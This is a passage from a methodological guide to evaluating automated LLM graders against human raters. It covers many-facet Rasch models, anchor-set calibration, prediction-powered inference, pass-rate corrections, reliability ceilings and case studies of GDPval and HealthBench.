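Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that the standard model also assumes that raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays constant. A rater who is strict only about economics breaks the second assumption. Their extended model allows for such raters, and for scores that depend on the previous item or change as the rater goes on. Each addition requires estimating another quantity, so a team with six raters and a few hundred memos should probably start with the standard model and check where it fits badly.

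It is useful to check whether the steps rise in order. A memo should have to be better to get an 8 rather than a 7 than to get a 7 rather than a 6. If it doesn't, raters may not be distinguishing between those scores. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the model to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. The collection's creators had already reduced a question about genocide from five possible answers to two because people's steps were out of order. Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered steps again when nine language models answered the original questions. On a question about violence, the models agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76) even though their steps were out of order.

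### OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the many-facet model to reanalyse OpenAI's ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had given 6,312 ratings on four qualities. The summaries came from 17 versions of AI models, from people, and from a simple method that copied an article's first three sentences. Many summaries had only one rater. For the 371 summaries scored by two or more people, the quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values are low partly because many scores were near the top of the scale.

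T5, a Google model trained on example summaries, ranked first among the AI models on the original averages. A model trained on news summaries came second, followed by one trained on human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. The raters who scored the better of these two, including Rater 10, were severe and tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

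This shows that the choice of raters can affect which system seems best, but there is no outside standard to confirm that the adjusted ranking is better. The adjusted scores are also harder to compare across systems because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each one, and separate models can set their zero points differently. The data could not support a joint model of all the systems. They describe the work as a proof of concept. A stronger test would have a new panel score summaries from all the systems, with every rater scoring every summary. Differences in rater severity could then not favour any system, and the researchers could check which of the two rankings the new averages support.

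### When disagreement is information

The methods so far treat disagreement as error around one correct score, but sometimes raters disagree because the rubric is unclear. If it rewards "adequate evidence" without defining "adequate", one rater may want two sources and another a controlled experiment. A severity correction would make their scores more alike without settling what evidence the team meant to require.

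Raters also assume a purpose when nobody states one. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less likely to report a broken rule than the features that would break it, perhaps because they were thinking of the consequences. Similarly, some of the memo team's raters may assume that a low score gets a memo rejected, and others that it only guides revision.

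The many-facet model can help locate these problems, because some items will still have ratings far from its predictions after it accounts for severity and quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured this for the SummEval summaries, comparing the three experts with seven of the larger language models they tested. The two panels' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but their measures of which judgments were hard had a correlation of only 0.09. With just three experts, the human measure of difficulty is noisy, which would lower the second correlation. Still, a team shouldn't assume that the memos language models disagree on are the ones people find difficult.

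Even a single rater may think that more than one score is defensible. Suppose half of a panel calls a comment toxic and half doesn't. The votes could look the same whether every rater had a firm opinion or every rater thought both answers were reasonable and picked one at random. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters for a response set, which contains every answer they consider reasonable. They prove that single answers can't reveal the response sets unless raters have instructions for when several answers fit, such as to choose "maybe".

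Their experiments covered 11 rating tasks and eight language models as graders. Choosing the grader that best matched people's single answers sometimes led to a poor choice. On one toxicity task, the grader chosen this way was 30% worse than the best grader at matching human decisions about which comments to filter. The best grader had ranked seventh out of eight at matching single answers. When more than one answer is reasonable, people and models can choose differently, so a grader might share the raters' view of which answers are reasonable and still give different single answers.

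However, Guerdan and colleagues had only single answers from people, so they simulated the response sets by varying how often someone who gave a negative answer would also have accepted a positive one. They based the range of this rate on the language models' behaviour. The 30% figure therefore shows how bad the choice can be under plausible assumptions, not how bad it usually is. A team can measure this for its own task without starting over. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to recover most of the benefit. The memo team could ask raters for the lowest and highest scores they would defend on 100 memos, although this would take them longer.

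Fleisig and colleagues go further and argue for treating variation between raters as meaningful information. An average can hide the views of a small group that knows more about the subject or has more at stake, and a majority vote discards them. If one of the memo team's three raters is the only economist, her low score on an economics memo may deserve more than the one-third weight it gets in the mean.

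An obvious objection to keeping disagreement is that decisions need one number, because a team must either accept a memo or reject it, and either release a system or not. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that most research in favour of keeping disagreement still tests systems against majority labels, partly because systems usually produce a single output. They also recognise that a team that keeps every opinion needs some way to remove careless answers. Small panels add to the difficulty because they reveal little about the full distribution of opinions. If half of all qualified raters would fail a memo, three raters chosen at random will still be unanimous 25% of the time.

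Even when a decision needs one number, the team can keep every rating and combine them differently for different uses. The mean makes sense for comparing systems. For a memo that will inform an expensive decision, one low score from a qualified rater may justify another review. The team should choose these rules before it sees how each grader performs, or it could pick whichever rule favours the grader it already prefers. It should also have a larger panel score a sample of the memos, to learn how often opinion is really split.

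### Raters who rely on a language model

All these methods work less well when raters' errors aren't independent. A rater who sees the automated grader's score before choosing her own is no longer independent of it. Suppose her own scores would correlate at 0.50 with the grader's and have the same spread. If she moves 30% of the way toward the grader's score each time, the correlation rises to 0.73, although the grader hasn't improved. Adding more raters won't help if they have all seen the same score. Showing raters the grader's output may save time in routine work, but the team shouldn't use those ratings to test the grader.

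Raters can cause the same problem by asking a language model for scores without telling the team. If that model is also the team's grader, the team is partly comparing the grader with itself. When a third of the ratings are copied this way, and the copied scores have the same average and spread as the others, a correlation of 0.50 between the ratings and the grader rises to 0.67.

Having the raters use different models would help only a little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of seven language models, each from a different family, whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only 1.93 independent votes.

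Statistical weighting can make this worse. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a method that assumes raters are independent can choose the wrong label even if it uses the correct accuracy for each rater. Suppose two raters copy their answers from the same model, which is right 70% of the time, and a third works alone and is right 80% of the time. When the pair disagrees with the third rater, a method that treats all three as independent gives the pair's answer a 58% chance of being right. The actual chance is 37%, because the pair's two answers are really one opinion. Dawid-Skene would probably also overestimate the pair's accuracy, because they always agree with each other. On one of the four data sets in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dawid-Skene was 70.7% accurate, compared with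 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

A score from 0 to 10 doesn't show who produced it, so undisclosed use of a language model is hard to spot. Asking for written reasons helps to catch careless raters, but a language model can write those too. The team could compare each rater's scores with those of several popular models and look more closely at anyone who matches a model much better than she matches her colleagues. She may just judge memos as the model does, so the team could have her score 20 new memos in a supervised session without access to other software. If her scores then match the model's much less closely, she was probably copying its scores before. Twenty memos would be enough to expose someone who copied nearly every score, but not someone who asked a model only about the hardest memos.

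## Calibrating the grader on an anchor set

The memo team's AI system has written 10,000 memos, far too many for the team's raters to read. A language model could grade them all, and the team could report the average without collecting more human ratings. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pass/fail grader's verdicts alone are enough to rank systems, though not to find their true pass rates, if the grader passes good work more often than bad and has the same error rates on every system's work. With three or more score levels, even the ranking may be impossible to recover, however much work the grader scores.

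For example, a grader might give two systems' memos these scores from 1 to 3:

| | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
| System B | 35% | 25% | 40% | 2.05 |

If the grader makes no mistakes, System B is better. But if the grader gives a 2 to 40% of the memos that deserve a 1, and makes no other mistakes, System A is better, with a true average of 1.87 compared with 1.82 for System B. The grader's scores fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, the team needs an anchor set, a fixed group of memos with reference scores from people.

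### Drawing and splitting the anchor set

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Draw memos at random from those the grader will score.
2. Have raters score them without seeing the grader's scores, and combine the ratings into reference scores.
3. Split the memos at random into a tuning part and a held-out part.
4. Use the tuning part to improve the grader's instructions and fit a correction to its scores.
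5. Run the finished grader on the held-out part and measure the error that remains.

The memo team draws 300 memos, using 100 for tuning and holding out 200. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt counts as tuning. If the team tried 20 equally good prompts, each with a true correlation of 0.76 with the raters and with unrelated errors, the best would typically appear to reach about 0.84 on the 100 tuning memos. The held-out memos would show the real figure only if the team hadn't used them to choose the prompt.

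Random sampling can seem wasteful. A team with two automated graders might prefer to have people rate the memos on which the graders disagree, since those seem to need checking most. The trouble is that the main grader probably makes larger errors on those memos than on the rest:

| | Graders agree | Graders disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Number of memos | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Main grader's average score minus raters' | 0.4 | 1.9 |

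Across all 10,000 memos, the grader's scores are on average 0.7 points too high (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.9). If people rate only memos on which the graders disagree, the team will estimate the error at 1.9 points. If people rate 100 memos from each group and the team takes a simple average, the estimate will be 1.15 points.

Weighting corrects the second mistake. Each rated memo from the first group stands for 80 memos and each from the second stands for 20, which brings the average error back to 0.7. The weighted average from this uneven sample can be slightly more precise than the average from a random one. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point where the graders agree and 2 where they disagree, the standard error is 0.089, compared with 0.099 for 200 memos drawn at random. But weighting can't correct the average if the team rated no memos from the first group.

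Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) sketch a general version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that divides each rated item's remaining error by the probability of selecting that item. The team therefore has to record these probabilities when it draws the sample. This gets harder if it keeps choosing new memos based on the ratings so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods assume the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results, and offers a method for rankings that allows this dependence.

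### Offset, line or curve

On the tuning memos, the grader averages 7.1 and the raters 6.4. The simplest correction subtracts the 0.7-point offset from every score. But if the grader avoids the ends of the scale, an offset will leave its best scores too low and its worst too high. A straight line can stretch the scores as well as shift them. Its slope is

correlation × (standard deviation of reference scores / standard deviation of grader's scores)

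If the reference scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the grader's have one of 1, and the correlation is 0.76, the slope is 1.52. The two corrections give these results:

| Correction | Memo graded 5 | Memo graded 7 | Memo graded 9 | Standard deviation of remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.7 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| 6.4 + 1.52 × (score − 7.1) | 3.2 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 1.3 |

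A third choice is a monotone curve, which can bend but never falls as the grader's score rises. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) fits one using isotonic regression. This method averages the reference scores at each level of the grader's score, then merges neighbouring levels whose averages are out of order. If 20 memos graded 6 have an average reference score of 5.6, and 30 memos graded 7 average only 5.1, the curve assigns all 50 their combined average of 5.3.

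A curve can fit noise more easily than a line can, and 100 memos may include only a handful that the grader scored below 4. The team should use a curve only if it leaves clearly smaller errors on memos that weren't used to fit it. The team should also check the errors separately for long and short memos, or for different subjects. Landesberg and Narayan offer a version of their curve that accounts for length, because a grader that rewards long answers will otherwise still score them too high after calibration.

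The remaining error is 1.3 points, so raters could easily give a 4 to a memo with a corrected score of 6. The corrected scores also vary less than the raters' scores. If both follow a bell curve, 24% of the reference scores fall below 5, but only 18% of the corrected scores do. The team therefore shouldn't use corrected scores to count how many memos miss a cutoff.

### Correcting an average

For the average of many memos, the team can remove the grader's bias without knowing what causes it. The grader averages 7.0 on the 10,000 memos. On the 200 held-out anchor memos, it averages 7.1 and the raters average 6.4, so

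corrected average = 7.0 − (7.1 − 6.4) = 6.3

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The result is a little below the raters' average of 6.4 because the grader's scores suggest the anchor memos were slightly better than the rest.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the anchor set. The differences between the grader's scores and the reference scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, so the standard error is

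√(1.0² / 10,000 + 1.4² / 200) ≈ 0.10

and the 95% interval is about 6.3 ± 0.2. Using only the raters' scores for the 200 memos, the team would have 6.4 ± 0.28.

With a bad enough grader, this method is worse than ignoring the grader. If the grader's scores varied as much as the raters' and correlated with them at only 0.4, the differences would have a standard deviation of 2.2, larger than the 2.0 of the reference scores themselves. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader a weight, w:

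corrected average = raters' anchor average + w × (grader's overall average − grader's anchor average)

A weight of 0 leaves the grader out, and a weight of 1 gives the simple method. The best weight is close to the slope of the fitted line. Here the best weight is about 1.5, which gives 6.25 ± 0.18.

Chen and colleagues simulated cases in which the relation between the grader's scores and the true scores was curved. The intervals around all the corrected averages contained the true average about as often as they should, even when the correction used a straight line, but flexible curves gave the narrowest intervals. Choosing the wrong shape therefore makes a corrected average less precise without biasing it, but it can bias the corrected scores for individual memos.

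Arawjo gives a formula for how much the grader helps. If n of N memos have human ratings and the grader's correlation with the raters is r, the corrected average is as precise as one based on

n / [1 − r² × (1 − n/N)]

human-rated memos. With a correlation of 0.76, the team's 200 memos are worth about 460. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 265. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.63, and considers a grader not worth using below 0.2, or about 0.45. The graders that Sunkavalli tested on Brazilian essays fall between the two.

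Tests on real votes show how small the gain can be. Chen and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers, to estimate how often one model beat each of three others. They treated 10% of the votes as the anchor set and repeated the random split 1,000 times. In some cases, the 90% intervals from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as intended, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. By the standard formula, intervals from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide. Correcting the verdicts removed the bias but added no visible precision, because these graders were weak.

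### Correcting a pass rate

If the grader only passes or fails memos, the team can describe its errors with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good memos that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad memos that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical screening:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

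With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 60%, the true rate is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. This checks out for 100 memos of which 50 are good, because the grader passes 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, 60 in total.

Lee and colleagues simulated this grader 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 graded items and 200 anchor items. The grader overstated true rates below 75% and understated those above. Intervals based on its raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 rates, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

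The corrected estimate can still be imprecise, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies every error in the numerator. With 200 anchor memos, half of them good, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raters' verdicts on the anchor memos alone | 50% ± 7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 50% ± 9 points |
| PPI++ | 50% ± 5.5 points |

Lee and colleagues found that none of seven graders was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena for this correction to beat human votes alone, though one of them was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

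The correction can still work when the share of good memos changes. If 80% of next month's memos are good, the same grader will pass 78% of them, and the formula will correct this to 80%. Prediction-powered inference with the old anchor set would subtract the old 10-point difference and get 68%. But the formula is right only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they might change if the new memos are longer or contain subtler mistakes.

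If the share of passed memos in the anchor set differs from the grader's overall pass rate, the memos have to be weighted to match it. In the example, 75% of the passed memos and 12.5% of the failed ones are good. Checking 100 of each would make the grader's sensitivity appear to be 0.86 and its specificity 0.78. The corrected pass rate would then be 59.5%, almost the same as the uncorrected 60%. Weighting the passed memos by 60 and the failed ones by 40 brings it back to 50%.

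### Errors in the ratings

These corrections treat the reference scores as correct. Random rating errors do little harm to an average because they mostly cancel. Any error that remains is already included in the 1.4-point standard deviation, so it widens the interval without shifting it.

Errors that the raters share carry over to the corrected average. If the panel is 0.5 points too lenient, the raters' 6.4 should have been 5.9 and the corrected average should be 5.8 instead of 6.3. A larger anchor set would make the team more confident in the average without correcting this error. With 2,000 anchor memos, the interval would shrink to 6.3 ± 0.06, but its center would still be 0.5 points too high.

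A panel could be this lenient by chance. The team estimated from its pilot that the variance in severity between raters was 0.50, so the average severity of six raters has a standard error of √(0.50 / 6), or 0.29 points. The interval of ± 0.2 includes only the uncertainty from the choice of memos. If the team wants to generalize to comparable raters, the interval is closer to ± 0.6, and narrowing it much would require more raters rather than more memos.

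For pass-fail verdicts, even random errors cause bias. Take a grader that is right 90% of the time and human labels that are also right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The grader therefore appears to be right only 82% of the time. If it instead made exactly the same mistakes as the raters, it would appear to be right 100% of the time.

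Rater errors also bias the corrected pass rate. If only 20% of memos are good, raters who are right 90% of the time will pass 26%, because they wrongly pass more bad memos than they wrongly fail good ones. The grader's sensitivity will appear to be 0.65 instead of 0.9, and the corrected pass rate will be 26% no matter how large the anchor set is.

This makes raw agreement figures hard to interpret. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched human choices in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. With ties ignored and errors assumed to be independent, GPT-5.2 would have been right about 81% of the time if the human votes were right 80% of the time, but only about 70% if the votes were right 95% of the time.

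### Comparing systems

When a grader is used to compare two systems, its bias cancels out only if it is equally biased toward both. Arawjo simulated graders whose bias differed between groups, and counted how often standard tests on the raw scores found differences that weren't there. On rating scales, the false-positive rate was highest when the grader's agreement with people was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range that many researchers would call almost perfect. This is probably because such a grader has little random error to hide its bias, so a test picks up the bias easily.

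A grader's bias can also hide a real difference. In another of Arawjo's simulated examples, a developer tells a system to write more plainly, which improves its feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter. The grader favors longer feedback and scores the new version 0.08 points below the old one, even though it agrees closely with human ratings of 15 items per version (intraclass correlation 0.83). The developer can correct for this bias without knowing that length is the problem. Prediction-powered inference with the same human ratings puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

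To get this benefit, the team needs anchor memos from both systems. If both systems wrote about the same topics, Arawjo recommends choosing topics at random and rating both memos on each.

Using a single anchor set for two systems saves money but can badly distort the comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity with one anchor set shared between the models widened the estimated gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

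The correction failed because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the formula, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each system, along with the difference between them. That check would have given a clear warning in biology, but it would not have been enough in mathematics, where the models were practically tied and the grader's accuracy did not clearly differ between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind in mathematics, while PPI++ with separate anchor sets found no clear difference. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points.

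Landesberg and Narayan propose a compromise that needs fewer ratings. They fit the correction curve on one system, then rate a small sample from each new system and test whether the average remaining error is zero. They tested this on five systems answering 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. The curve passed for most of the new systems but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose corrected scores were too high. However, GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, so the study shows that the method can recover one model's scores from another's, but not how well it would work with human ratings.

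A small sample can also miss a moderate change. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 1.3, the average error on 50 memos has an interval of ± 0.36, so a new system could pass the test even if the correction were a third of a point off.

### The UK AI Security Institute's regression framework

The methods so far estimate how far off the grader is, and a regression can help explain why. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, model each score as the result of an underlying tendency:

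tendency = baseline + grader + system + item + (grader × item)

The grader term measures how generous each person or program is. The system and item terms account for differences in system quality and question difficulty, and the last term accounts for a grader being unusually strict on a particular question. Cut points divide the tendency into scores from 1 to 10, like the steps in the many-facet Rasch model. If an automated grader's effect is 1 unit lower than a person's, a memo with a 50% chance of getting at least an 8 from the person has a 27% chance of getting at least an 8 from the automated grader.

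Researchers can add terms for whatever bias they suspect. A term for length shows whether a grader rewards longer answers, and a term for each pairing of grader and system shows whether a grader favours its own developer's models. The framework can also treat human and automated graders as two groups and pull the estimate for any grader with few scores toward its group's average. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary of the work, describes the main benefit as checking graders and comparing systems in the same analysis.

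In one example from Dubois and colleagues, human and automated graders agreed so poorly that Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. Alpha rose substantially when the team removed each grader's general strictness from the model and simulated the scores again. The disagreement had therefore come mostly from differences in strictness, which a simple offset can correct. If alpha had stayed low, the team would have needed a better grader or a clearer rubric.

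All the examples use simulated data, so they show what the framework can detect, not how common each problem is. The regression also needs the right terms. If a grader favours one system and the regression has no term for this, the estimated gap between the systems will be wrong. Prediction-powered inference with random anchor memos from each system will still remove the bias. The memo team could use the regression to find out what is wrong with its grader and prediction-powered inference to report its results.

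### How large the anchor set should be

Arawjo recommends human ratings for at least 30 items per system, and his software refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15. These are minimums for the statistics to work properly, and a useful answer may take many more. If three raters spend 15 minutes each on every memo, the team can expect roughly the following:

| Held-out anchor memos | Rating time | Interval for the average | Interval for the pass rate |
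|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22.5 hours | ± 0.5 | ± 14 points |
| 100 | 75 hours | ± 0.28 | ± 8 points |
| 200 | 150 hours | ± 0.2 | ± 5.5 points |
| 800 | 600 hours | ± 0.1 | ± 3 points |

The intervals for the average use the simple method, and those for the pass rate use PPI++. Both leave out uncertainty about the panel's severity.

If the team needs only an average, one rating each for 600 memos is again better than three each for 200, and takes the same 150 hours. By the pilot's estimates, the variance of the differences would rise from 1.96 to 3.46, but the interval would still shrink from ± 0.2 to ± 0.15. Three ratings per memo make more sense for the tuning part, where people will read individual disagreements and need to know whether the grader or a single rater differs from the rest.

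The team won't know the standard deviation of the differences until it has some ratings. It could rate 50 memos first, estimate the standard deviation, and calculate the number it needs as

(1.96 × standard deviation / desired margin)²

With a standard deviation of 1.4 and a margin of 0.2, the team needs 188 memos. It should choose this number before calculating a corrected average, because adding memos until it liked the result would make the interval invalid.

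## What agreement with humans can and cannot show

The memo team's grader correlates at 0.76 with the reference scores. The grader may often score memos wrongly, or it may score them well while the reference scores contain a lot of rating error. The team can estimate how much of the gap between 0.76 and 1 comes from the raters.

### The ceiling

Suppose the grader's scores and the reference scores each combine a stable part with random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they don't change the covariance between the two sets of scores, but they make each set vary more, which lowers the correlation:

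observed correlation = true correlation × √(grader's reliability × reference scores' reliability)

A language model that gives a memo the same score every time has a reliability of 1 in this formula. Its consistent errors on particular memos lower the true correlation rather than its reliability. The highest observed correlation the grader can reach is the square root of the reference scores' reliability, which it reaches when the true correlation is also 1.

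*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) analysed a speaking test for learners of English in which a single rater's reliability was 0.371. A perfect grader would correlate at only √0.371, or 0.61, with one such rater. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.64, so a perfect grader would correlate at 0.80 with that mean.

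The memo team's reference scores have a variance of 4.00. Each score is the mean of three ratings, so by the pilot's estimates its error variance is 2.25 / 3, or 0.75. The reliability is therefore 3.25 / 4.00, or 0.81, and the ceiling on the grader's correlation with the scores is the square root of that, 0.90. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.76 by 0.90 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.84. About 0.10 of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect correlation comes from rating error, and most of the rest comes from the grader.

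This estimate depends heavily on the reliability figure, and a figure that is too low makes the grader look better than it is. If the pilot's reliability estimate had been 0.55, the estimated true correlation would have been 1.02, which is impossible. A team that gets a result near 1 should check how uncertain its reliability estimate is before trusting the result.

### Three comparisons

Researchers often defend a grader by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. For example, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, report that their grader's correlation with human raters was similar to the raters' correlation with one another. Whether this is impressive depends on what each score was compared with. For raters with a reliability of 0.371, the expected correlations are:

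| Compared with | Another rater | A perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Mean of three raters | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Mean of 80 raters | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Human-human agreement usually means the correlation between two individual raters, which is 0.37 here. It is low because both raters make errors. A perfect grader would correlate more highly with a single rater, because only that rater's errors would lower the correlation. Comparing the grader with a panel's mean rating would raise the correlation further, because averaging removes much of the individual raters' error.

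A mediocre automated grader can therefore score higher than human raters on measured agreement. If its true correlation is 0.75, its correlation with the mean of three raters will be 0.60. That is well above the correlations of 0.37 between two raters and 0.49 between a rater and the panel, but far below the ceiling of 0.80.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives these ceilings and applies them to two sets of essays, using quadratic weighted kappa:

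| | ASAP essays | ELLIPSE essays |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Expected for a grader as accurate as one rater | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Expected for a perfect grader | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Grader based on BERT, an older language model | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Best published grader in the comparison | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The reference score in both sets is the mean or sum of two ratings. On the ASAP essays, the BERT grader had reached the level of human-human agreement but still had room to improve, because its agreement with the reference score was below the level expected of a single rater. The best published graders had passed that level, but the comparison is approximate because their developers used somewhat different scores or test essays.

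Uto also simulated noisy raters scoring from 0 to 10, so the correct scores were known. With the noisiest raters, kappa between two raters was 0.48, while predictions that matched the correct scores exactly had a kappa of 0.80 against the raters' rounded mean.

To compare a grader fairly with a human rater, the team should compare both with the mean of the other raters. Including the rater's own rating in that mean would partly compare her with herself. With three raters and a reliability of 0.371, her expected correlation is 0.45 with the mean of the other two but 0.76 with the mean of all three, so including her rating could make a good grader look worse than a person.

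### A speaking test with 80 raters

The speaking test offers an unusually good standard. It has 140 recordings of 90-second role-plays about part-time jobs, and about 80 trained raters scored each one on ten qualities from 0 to 10. Uehara graded the 130 recordings that came from learners and had usable audio.

The grader combines two fluency scores. One comes from five measurements, such as the share of time spent silent and the number of words between pauses. The other comes from a language model that reads a transcript. Uehara did not fit the grader to the human ratings.

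| Comparison, for fluency | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with another, on average | 0.39 |
| One rater with the panel, average rater | 0.62 |
| One rater with the panel, median rater | 0.73 |
| Grader with the panel | 0.82 |
| Ceiling for a grader against the panel | 0.99 |

The grader agreed with the panel better than 81% of the raters did, which is good evidence that it could replace a typical rater for ranking learners' fluency. The best rater reached 0.88, so the paper's title is wrong to say that the grader beat a human ceiling. The average of 0.62 is also easy to beat, because some raters agreed poorly with everyone else. The median of 0.73 better shows what a typical rater can do.

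The grader's measured correlation with human ratings depends heavily on the size of the panel. Correcting its 0.82 correlation with the panel for the panel's small remaining error gives a true correlation of 0.83. By the formula, the same grader would have a correlation of about 0.66 with the mean of three raters and 0.50 with a single rater. Someone who saw only the 0.50 might reject a grader that does better than most trained people.

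### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal and nursing work. Experts in each occupation compared an AI system's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The average comparison took over an hour. The paper's automated grader, built from GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

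Both figures measure agreement with individual experts, so they are comparable. The scoring gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called everything a tie would therefore score at least 50%, so the five-point gap should be judged on a scale that starts at 50%, not zero.

A grader could agree with experts more often than the 70.8% at which experts agree with each other. If we ignore ties and assume that each expert has the same chance of picking the better work on every task, 70.8% agreement implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would then match an individual expert about 82% of the time, and the actual grader would be right about 74% of the time.

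But suppose instead that experts all agree on some tasks and are evenly split on the rest. No grader could match an individual expert more than about 71% of the time, and this grader would be right on 88% of the tasks where experts agree. Three experts graded each piece of AI work, which is too few to tell the two cases apart, because all three would agree 56% of the time in either case.

The average also hides a difference between systems. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models, and they cite evidence that models often favour their own answers. This could distort a comparison between OpenAI's models and other companies' even if overall agreement were excellent. In a later version of their paper, they repeat the agreement figures and still recommend comparison by human experts.

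### HealthBench

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, scores answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemma 4 and tested the new grader on OpenAI's set of 29,511 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. Two to five physicians made each judgment.

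Gemma scored 0.698 on macro F1 when compared with each physician, and the physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others. Macro F1 balances false alarms and misses for both "met" and "not met". Gemma was therefore at least as close to an individual physician as another physician would be, but the scores don't show how close a perfect grader would have come, or whether Gemma agreed with the physicians' majority.

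Passing this test didn't make Gemma's benchmark scores interchangeable with GPT-4.1's. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma grade answers from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose HealthBench scores, as graded by GPT-4.1, were already public. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1's on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on its hard questions and 6.4 points lower on the set that uses only the physicians' consensus criteria. These differences don't show which grader is right, and they vary too much for subtracting one constant to convert one grader's scores into the other's.

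The same paper includes all three comparisons for a separate task, in which clinicians chose the better of two medical answers. Across 1,325 pairs of answers, kappa was 0.22 between two clinicians, 0.31 between a clinician and the most common choice among the others, and 0.36 between Gemma and that choice. The fair comparison is 0.36 with 0.31, which puts Gemma 0.05 ahead of the average clinician. Comparing 0.36 with 0.22 would give a lead of 0.14, almost three times as large.

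Gemma's kappa rose to 0.58 on the 576 pairs where all the clinicians agreed. The paper's abstract gives a similar figure, 0.564, for a vote of three language models on these pairs. Selecting unanimous cases removes much of the rating error, but also most of the hard cases.

### RAND's autograder study

Dev and colleagues at RAND compared scores from an automated grader and from nonexperts with the same set of expert scores. This compares the grader fairly with the nonexperts, but it can't show whether the grader matches an expert.

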